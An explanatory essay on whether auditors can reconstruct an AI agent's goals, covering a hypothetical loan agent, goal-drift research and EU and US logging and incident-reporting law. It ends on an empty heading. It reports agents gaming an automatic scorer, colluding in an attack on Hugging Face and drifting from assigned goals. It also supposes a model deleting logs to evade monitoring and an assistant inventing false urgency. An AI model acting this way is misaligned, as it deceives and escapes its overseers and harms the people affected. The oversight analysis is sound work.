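# Can an auditor reconstruct what an AI system was trying to do?

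## What it means to ask what an AI system was trying to do

In an AI audit, someone checks how an AI system behaved against the rules, contracts or promises that applied to it. Regulators and accident investigators do similar work. Most of their questions are about actions, such as which records the system opened, what it sent and whom it turned down. Sometimes they also need to know what the system was trying to do. For example, a bank may have no problem if its software refused a loan because the applicant looked unlikely to repay, but it does have one if the software refused the same loan to save time. The refusal letter may be identical in both cases.

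In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder reported that METR wanted the investigations to cover the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct an AI agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. However, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established way to reliably attribute goals to such systems.

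### The system and the record it leaves

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. Its general abilities and habits are stored in its weights, numbers set by training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Everything specific to the current task reaches it through its context, which is all the text it can use when producing a given step, including instructions, documents, and the results of earlier steps. Two copies with identical weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ.

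An agent is an AI system that works towards a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to query a database or send a message. In the usual design, a language model writes its reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result in its context, and repeats these steps until it finishes or runs out of budget. Arghal and colleagues studied a very simple agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a maze written as text and had it reason and then move up, down, left or right, one square at a time, towards a goal square.

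The transcript is the full record of one such run. It includes inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and, where the operator keeps it, the reasoning text (the chain of thought). A log is narrower and contains the events that software records automatically as it runs. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates what the agent produced, such as reflections and tool inputs, from what the environment returned, such as tool outputs and error messages. When a system may have acted on a mistake, an auditor needs that separation to tell whether the false information came from the environment or the agent.

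### An invented case

The following case is invented. A lender uses an agent to process loan applications. The agent's instructions are to rank applications by default risk (the chance that the borrower will not repay) and to refer doubtful ones to a person. At 10:42 on 3 June it declines application 4417 without referral. An auditor considers these explanations:

- **H1:** the agent was assessing risk.
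- **H2:** the agent was clearing the queue before an hourly deadline.
- **H3:** the agent was assessing risk but wrongly believed that the referral desk was closed.

Under H1, the agent rated 4417 a clear bad risk, so the instruction to refer never applied. Under H3, it had doubts and would have referred the application if it had thought anyone was there to receive it. The agent has the same goal under H1 and H3 but a different belief. All of the explanations fit the logged action, and an action is usually consistent with several goals.

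### Four meanings of "its goal"

If the auditor asks the lender what the agent's goal was, the lender will probably produce the agent's instructions. These establish the **assigned objective**, which is what someone told the system to do in this run, together with its permissions, limits and budget. The auditor needs the version of these documents that was in force at 10:42 on 3 June. If the lender also set the hourly deadline, the deadline is part of the assigned objective too, and H2 then describes an agent that put one instruction ahead of another.

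The **intended purpose** of a system is the use its provider specifies in the documentation. The term comes from the EU's AI Act, which also defines AI systems partly by their objectives. Under the Act, the provider develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, here the lender, uses it professionally. The intended purpose can conflict with the assigned objective before the agent has done anything. For example, a provider might sell a tool for ranking applications, and a lender might then give it the power to decline them.

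Neither kind of document can settle which of H1, H2 and H3 is true. All three are claims about the **operative goal**, the outcome that explains the system's choices at a given time. An outcome explains a choice if the system would have chosen differently had the outcome not depended on that choice. The evidence has to come from the run, meaning what the agent did and what it wrote beforehand, and from tests of how its choice varies with its circumstances.

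A **trained disposition** is a stable tendency that a model acquired in training and that shows across many runs. One run is poor evidence for it. Some of the mazes that Arghal and colleagues built had a key but no door, and the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In those mazes, 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Someone who watched a single run would most likely have seen no interest in the key. Even the repeated pattern doesn't show where the tendency came from. To find that out, an investigator needs information about training, which usually only the developer has.

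An investigation of a real incident had this same limit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' operative goals during those days at length but contains very little on their trained dispositions. One researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they acted on each other's requests. The investigators did not confirm this because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

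### Why the time matters

The same investigation gives a good reason to include a clock time in the question. Each agent started with a task from a computer-security test, and its instructions allowed only one specific way of solving it. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents stuck with such a task usually began looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. One of them worked for hours, concluded that its task could not be done, and posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and they later exchanged requests and assignments. About 700 eventually joined the attack. So an agent's assigned objective could stay the same while its operative goal changed, first when the task looked hopeless and again when another agent asked for something.

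Even at a single moment, an agent may have more than one motive. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour, with more than one label allowed per agent. The labels recorded interest in the scorer for 97 agents, a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour for 25, and helping peers for 21. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but labelling errors could not easily explain so much overlap between motives.

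Researchers have also produced such shifts on purpose. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and tests for it when agents face competing goals or have spent time pursuing another goal as a means to an end. All the agents in that evaluation drifted more in long tasks under adversarial pressure. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when their context contained the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it.

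For application 4417, the auditor therefore needs the context as it stood at 10:42, not just the instructions from the start of the day. The agent may have ranked applications by risk all morning, then changed its approach when the queue grew or a message came in from another system.

### Intention as a counterfactual

Researchers often avoid the word "intention" and write that a system "acts as if" it were pursuing something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) objects that the meaning of this phrase is unclear, and offers a definition that an observer can test. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants but would have no reason to if they were sure to grow anyway. By this definition,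 she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

The definition also distinguishes aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it. Necessary steps toward a goal do count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

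In the loan case, the action is declining 4417 and the alternative is referring it. Suppose the queue were certain to be clear before the deadline whichever the agent chose. If referral then became just as good for the agent, clearing the queue was part of why it declined, which is H2. Under H1 and H3, the guarantee would not change how the two options compare for the agent. Agents can also act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues allow for this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. An agent might decline 4417 partly because of risk and partly for speed, and an auditor who varied only the queue could miss that both reasons mattered.

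"Just as good for the agent" refers to the agent's own preferences and picture of the world, which nobody can observe directly. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does the best thing available under every such intervention and switches behaviour only for a strict gain. No language model is known to meet that standard. They argue, citing a handful of conversations, that GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used, came close enough for the test to be informative.

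Some of their examples work well. In the video game CoinRun, researchers used rewards to train an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there for the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course. In one of the conversations, a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4's aim in the first reply was to get the user to seek help.

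In another conversation, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4, which was all it was supposed to change. An auditor who adds a line about an empty queue to the agent's context could run into the same problem.

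H3 is beyond this test for another reason, which is that intention depends on belief. Ward and colleagues borrow the story of Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. The auditor therefore has to establish separately what the agent believed about the referral desk. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why that is hard. Observers usually interpret an animal's actions by assuming that they know its basic drives. With a language model, they are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain the same action.

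### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that ascribing a goal to something is a way of predicting its behaviour. An observer taking what he called the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the implication that there is roughly no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well that description models its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this idea as the degree to which a supposed goal predicts a system's choices better than chance.

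Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Part of their case, as Arghal and colleagues summarise it, is that behavioural measures work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified. This is a serious problem for anyone asking an open question about what a model wants, but less of a problem for an auditor choosing between a few definite explanations of one decision. Other philosophers look for more than predictive success. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have genuine beliefs, desires and intentions, and examine their internal representations as well as their dispositions to act. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides some material for that approach, reporting an internal encoding of a model's upcoming sub-goal.

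Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested the predictive view fairly directly for beliefs, though not for goals. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to one kind of question and used it to predict its answers to the other kind. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The questions all concerned yes-or-no facts, and the researchers did not look for undeclared aims. Still, the results make it reasonable to treat what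 a capable model "believed" as a question that evidence can help answer. Smolin and Wilder also found that these beliefs shift while a model reasons, so a claim about what the system believed about the referral desk must specify a time, as a claim about its goal must.

The auditor can test H1, H2 and H3 without settling the dispute between these philosophers, because the three hypotheses predict different behaviour. If H2 is true, the agent should decline doubtful applications more often as the deadline approaches and go back to referring them when the queue is short. If H3 is true, it should refer 4417 once it has correct information about the desk. Testing the hypotheses requires a record of the queue, the desk's status and the agent's context at 10:42. Someone who thinks that goals are real inner states and someone who follows Dennett would make the same checks and expect the same results.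 They would disagree only about two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone could set up. The realist would say that a fact about the goal remains, perhaps one that a study of the model's internals could find, while the follower of Dennett would say that nothing is left to discover.

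## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The auditor can test H1, H2 and H3 only if the lender and its supplier kept the necessary records, either by choice or because the law required it. In the EU, the main law on this is the AI Act of 2024, which requires automatic logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. These changes delayed the logging duties but did not rewrite them.

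### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, an April 2026 article by the developer of a log-signing tool, gives the examples of scoring credit applications, filtering CVs and triaging emergency calls. The Act doesn't mention AI agents by name, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does.

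A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and an agent that ranks individual borrowers by their chance of default almost certainly profiles them.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on whoever turns a general-purpose language model into a loan agent and sells it, or puts it into service, under their own name. The model itself does not become high-risk, and its developer has separate duties under the Act. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so a lender that builds an agent on a purchased model is both provider and deployer, and has the logging duties of both. If the lender buys a finished agent, the seller is the provider.

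The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so even if these logging duties had been in force, they would probably not have covered the agents.

Under the amended Act, the logging requirement applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Help Net Security's article still gives the earlier Annex III date of 2 August 2026. A lender whose agent declined application 4417 in June 2026 had no duty under Article 12 to log the decision, and a lender will still have none in June 2027. Until December 2027, an auditor has to work with whatever records the lender kept for other reasons.

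### The duty to log

In the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. This is a requirement about design. The provider has to build a system that can log, and other articles require companies to keep the logs that it generates. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

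- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which is its review of experience with the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Article 12 comes closest to the question of aims when it uses the term "substantial modification", which covers changes that the provider had not planned for at the first assessment and that alter the system's intended purpose. A lender that lets a ranking tool decline applications may well be making such a change, and the log should help someone notice it. But if H2 is true, the agent started clearing the queue without anyone changing the system or its official use, and the definition does not easily fit that case.

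Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor could reconstruct a disputed match fairly well from these fields. Article 12 has no such list for a loan agent, so the provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes.

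The European Commission's text of *Article 13* covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use must describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. An auditor should ask for these instructions before opening the log, because a field such as "status 4" may be impossible to interpret without them. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

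Article 13 separately requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It does not settle whether deployers must know what led to an output in order to interpret it correctly. A lender could argue that it interprets "declined" correctly without knowing this. An auditor could reply that the lender has misread the output if it takes a decline for a judgement about risk when the agent was rushing.

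### How long the records last and who can see them

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it. *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. A provider or deployer that keeps logs for only six months could lawfully delete the entry for 3 June in early December, so it would be unavailable if an applicant complained in January.

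If a lender is a financial institution subject to internal-governance rules under EU financial services law, it must keep its AI logs as part of the documentation that law requires. The auditor therefore has to check the retention rules for the lender's sector as well as the AI Act.

The words "under their control" limit both duties. A lender may rent an agent that runs on its supplier's servers, and the supplier may send each request to a model developer. If only the model developer holds the agent's written reasoning, these articles don't require the lender or the supplier to keep it.

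Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and the records of its quality management system available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, much longer than the logs must be kept. An investigator who arrives in the third year may therefore find a complete description of how the provider meant the system to work but no logs of what it did.

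Article 21 requires a provider that receives a reasoned request from a public authority to hand over the documentation needed to show that the system complies, and to give access to the logs under the provider's control (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

*Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as is relevant and necessary to their task. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally its financial supervisor.

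Article 74 does not mention model weights or a working copy of the system, and an investigator needs at least one of them to re-run a decision. Authorities do keep their general powers under EU market surveillance law. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75 lets it request that information from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies. This could help with facts about the model, but it is less clear that the reasoning text from a particular occasion counts as information "related to" the model.

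Only public authorities have these powers. The lender's own audit department, or a consultant the lender hires, has no right of access under these articles, so any access depends on the contract with the supplier.

### Objectives in the definition, but not in the log

Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The Act distinguishes these objectives from the system's intended purpose, and defines a system's performance only as its ability to achieve that purpose. The word "implicit" suggests that a system can have objectives that nobody wrote down. Article 12 doesn't require the log to record explicit or implicit objectives.

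The technical documentation comes closer to recording what a system was trying to do. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires a description of the intended purpose and of "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. The developer of a traditional credit-scoring model trains it to reduce a chosen quantity, such as the error in predicting defaults. The developer can state that quantity in the documentation, and a reader can check whether it was a sensible choice.

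The same entry is less useful for an agent built on a general-purpose model. The agent's provider often had no part in training that model, so it may know little about what the training rewarded. Annex IV does require the provider to explain how it used or modified third-party systems. But the provider might have little to say about optimisation beyond its own instructions, such as ranking applications by default risk, which only restate the intended purpose.

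The Act does not expressly require anyone to keep a record of the lender's own instructions to its agent, including the hourly deadline, although they are part of the assigned objective. Annex IV does not clearly cover these instructions because they are not part of the provider's design, and the deployer duties listed in Article 26 do not include keeping old versions of them.

| Record | Who must keep it | For how long | What it must contain about aims |
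|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years from release | Intended purpose, and what the system is designed to optimise for |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, where they control them | At least six months, with separate rules for financial institutions | Nothing specific |
| Deployer's instructions to the agent | No express duty | No period set | Not applicable |

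The Act therefore requires a statement of aim from the design stage and a short-lived record of events, but nothing that would connect the two. An auditor can learn from the documentation that the agent was supposed to assess risk, and from the log that it declined 4417. Neither record has to show whether it declined 4417 because of the risk. A careful provider could partly connect them by logging a new instruction or a change in the queue as an event relevant to risk. Article 12 is broad enough to allow this, and perhaps in some cases to require it.

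### The draft standards

Technical standards will probably decide much of what providers log in practice. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The candidate for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing. The draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. The committee can still change the draft, and products that follow it are not yet presumed to comply.

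Under the draft, providers determine how much traceability their system needs by starting from hazardous situations, which are circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a possible source of harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including economic interference, so harm is not limited to physical accidents.

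Its examples of loggable events are mostly technical, such as changes in inputs, accuracy, use of computing resources, security status and data quality. But its definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. This could matter for 4417, because if the agent normally refers doubtful applications, a missing referral would be an event that a provider could decide to log. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the same draft, has headings for events that point to hazards, substantial modifications and problems after release. It has no heading for objectives or goals, although the clauses under its headings could still contain a requirement to log them.

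The European draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging that is also unfinished. According to ISO/IEC (2025), the international standard covers the capabilities a logging system should have and an information model for the events. It is meant to work with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage. In Smith's account, the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one links that specification to the Act.

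A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN published its German edition in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The logging draft has a section on the people who review results, but only for remote biometric identification.

### How much a log has to explain

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ordinary logs will not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share a high-risk task. These logs usually contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to the paper, many serious failures happen because nobody is sure who has authority to decide, a person hands over a task without checking the result, or a misunderstanding between person and system goes uncorrected, rather than because of a single bad output. Even a log of every tool call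 might not show these problems.

The paper proposes that logs also record, at a minimum, when authority passes between person and system, the system's declared and actual roles, when a person had the chance to intervene, how misunderstandings arose and were corrected, and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates this with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong information from an airline's chatbot. These examples can show that such records would be useful, but they are weaker evidence that the law already requires them, which is a question of legal interpretation.

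There is a good case for a narrower reading of Article 12. It requires "a level of traceability" that is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which need not include a full account of how people and software worked together. The drafters did require a record of human review for biometric identification, so leaving it out for other systems looks deliberate. The CEN draft also supports the narrower reading. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An account is sufficient if it lets a provider or authority verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

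The wider reading has some support in the Act too. One of the three purposes of logging is to help deployers monitor the system, and Article 14 requires that people can override its output or stop it. A lender can hardly tell whether its oversight works if the log doesn't record when people do either. No authority has had to choose between these readings yet, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. Based on the wording alone, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail as a general minimum.

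How much logging the Act requires in a particular case depends on how the provider describes the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the context and conditions of use. If the loan agent's documentation says only "screening of loan applications", the agent stayed within its purpose under H1, H2 and H3 alike, and a thin log is enough. If it says "ranking by default risk, with a person deciding all doubtful cases", an auditor could hardly verify that the agent stayed within its purpose from a log that doesn't show which cases were doubtful. This gives providers some reason to keep the description vague. An auditor who reviews a system before it goes into use can counter this by asking for a purpose specific enough to check against a log.

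### A minimal log for application 4417

Suppose the provider took the narrow reading and described the purpose loosely. Its log might contain the following for application 4417:

- **Time:** 3 June, 10:42
- **Versions:** agent 2.3, with the version number of the language model
- **Input:** application 4417, with a pointer to the applicant's file
- **Tool calls:** credit history retrieved, decision submitted
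- **Output:** declined, no referral
- **Errors:** none

Every line of this entry would read the same under each hypothesis, so it gives the auditor no reason to prefer one to another. An agent would retrieve the credit history and submit a refusal whether it judged the applicant a clear bad risk, was hurrying to meet the deadline, or had doubts but thought the referral desk was closed. "Errors: none" does not count against H3, because an incorrect message that the desk was closed could arrive without any software fault. The provider could still defend the entry as a record of what the system did, since it shows which version ran and would help the lender notice a sudden rise in refusals.

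The technical documentation doesn't help either. It might confirm that the supplier designed the agent to rank applications by default risk, but that would be true whichever hypothesis is right.

If a log of the whole day showed refusals rising sharply towards the end of each hour, H2 would look more likely. But the mix of applications might also differ at those times, and the auditor could not check this without knowing which ones were doubtful. Even a clear pattern would not show why the agent declined 4417 in particular.

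If the log also recorded the agent's own risk rating, an auditor could narrow down the possible explanations. A rating of "doubtful" would be strong evidence against H1, which says the agent thought 4417 was clearly a bad risk, but H2 and H3 would remain possible. A rating of "high risk" would favour H1 over H3. It would not rule out H2, because an agent in a hurry to finish might also give a careless rating.

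The records that the interaction-trace paper calls for could also show that the referral desk was open at 10:42 and that nobody there received the application. The auditor would then know that the belief in H3 was false, but would need the desk's status as it appeared in the agent's context to find out whether the agent held that belief. If the context listed the desk as closed, H3 would become a serious possibility. If it listed the desk as open, H3 would be hard to defend, and the auditor could concentrate on the risk rating and the queue.

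## Laws and cases that turn on a system's purpose

A few legal duties, though not most, depend on why a system acted, which makes the gaps in the log for application 4417 more important. One of these duties is in a California statute on the most capable AI models.

### Deception "to subvert" controls

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the following:

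- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights without authorisation, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place

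The last item, the deception clause, is the only one that doesn't require harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. The deception clause covers only behaviour that materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. An ordinary computer-security test, like the one OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, is not obviously such an evaluation. However, the clause would apply only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI itself.

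Suppose a model deletes part of its own activity log, and the developer's monitoring software then misses a forbidden action. The model may have deleted the entries to hide the action, or to free space on a full disk so it could finish its task. The gap in the log is the same in both cases, but only the first fits the natural meaning of deceiving someone "to subvert" monitoring. A regulator could instead read the clause to cover any behaviour that misleads the developer and defeats its monitoring, whatever its purpose. That reading would be easier to apply, but it would treat deleting logs to free disk space as deception. The statute does not define "deceptive techniques", so its text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

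The definition of catastrophic risk raises a similar problem. It includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". These crimes depend partly on a state of mind. For example, someone who takes another person's coat, honestly believing it is their own, has not stolen it. To apply the definition to a model that moved money out of an account, a regulator has to imagine a person doing the same thing and then decide what that person believed and wanted. The statute contains no instructions for this. The problem does not arise for cyberattacks, which the statute lists separately, without the comparison to a human.

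### What an incident report has to explain

New York and Illinois have copied the deception clause almost word for word. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' version is in SB 315, which takes effect the same day, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

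The states differ on when the developer must report. In California, the developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. A developer that has found the deleted log entries but doesn't yet know why the model deleted them could argue that it has not discovered an incident. That argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the developer has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A reasonable belief about the model's aim is enough to start the 72 hours, so the developer can't wait until it finishes investigating. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

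All three require the same four things in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. None requires the developer to explain what caused the behaviour. The system's aim comes up only in the reasons for qualifying, because a developer reporting under the deception clause has to say why it thinks the clause applies, which it could do in two sentences. California and New York let the developer file an amended report when it learns more but don't require one.

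New York's statute lets the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could eventually use this power to require an account of the incident's cause.

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI goes further. Following it is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents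 to the AI Office with "a root cause analysis". This must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

The initial report must include the chain of events but does not have to contain this analysis. It is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits the full analysis no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, so the developer may choose its fix before it has to give the regulator a complete explanation.

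| | Applies from | First report due | Cause of the behaviour | Aim of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | Only to show that the deception clause applies |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required, but the regulator may add to the list | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | As in California |
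| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required by the final report | Not expressly required |

There is some reason to think a root cause analysis should cover what the model was pursuing, although it could stop at the inputs and the failed safeguards. The Code tells developers to consider a model's propensities when they look for risks, and its list includes "goal-pursuing", power-seeking and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. If a developer identified one of these before release and an incident then seemed to display it, the propensity would be an obvious candidate for a contributing factor. The Code also defines deception partly by effects and patterns, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and partly by goals, since it includes behaviour in pursuit of goals that involve evading oversight.

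The American statutes make a reporting duty depend on a model's aim but don't require the evidence for that aim. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on harm, and its signatories must investigate why the harm happened. An accident investigator would get more from a final report under the Code, provided that the developer had signed the Code.

### What the Illinois audits cover

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits begin on 1 January 2028. California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

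The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer meets the statute's requirements for its published safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster, the audit report must cover compliance and material deviations, internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The firm's summary of the required contents does not include any finding about why a model behaved as it did.

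An auditor could still address that question indirectly. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to establish why a model deceived its monitors, an auditor could check whether it had done so. The developer can reduce what it has to prove by promising less, as with the intended purpose under the AI Act.

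### Manipulation by objective or by effect

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* gives the full wording. The distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes harm to financial interests in significant harm.

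Suppose a lender's chat assistant tells borrowers that a cheaper loan has just expired, when it hasn't, and many then take an expensive one. If the lender asked for this, the objective is easy to show from the lender's instructions. If nobody asked for it, the assistant may have learned in training that false urgency produces more signed contracts. An enforcement authority could then rely on the effect, without having to prove that a person or the assistant was trying to distort the borrowers' choices.

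But proving an effect instead of an objective satisfies only one part of the test. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, lists three conditions that must all be met: the technique, the objective or effect, and the harm. The word "purposefully" describes the technique, but it is less clear whose purpose it means. A provider could argue that a technique nobody planned can't be purposeful. The authority could answer that the sentence is about a *system* that deploys the technique, and that a false deadline is manipulative by its nature. The authority's reading fits the rest of the provision better, since proof by effect would be of little use if the authority still had to prove that a person planned the technique. Recital 29 also states that the provider or deployer need not have intended the significant harm.

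### How courts found purpose in earlier programs

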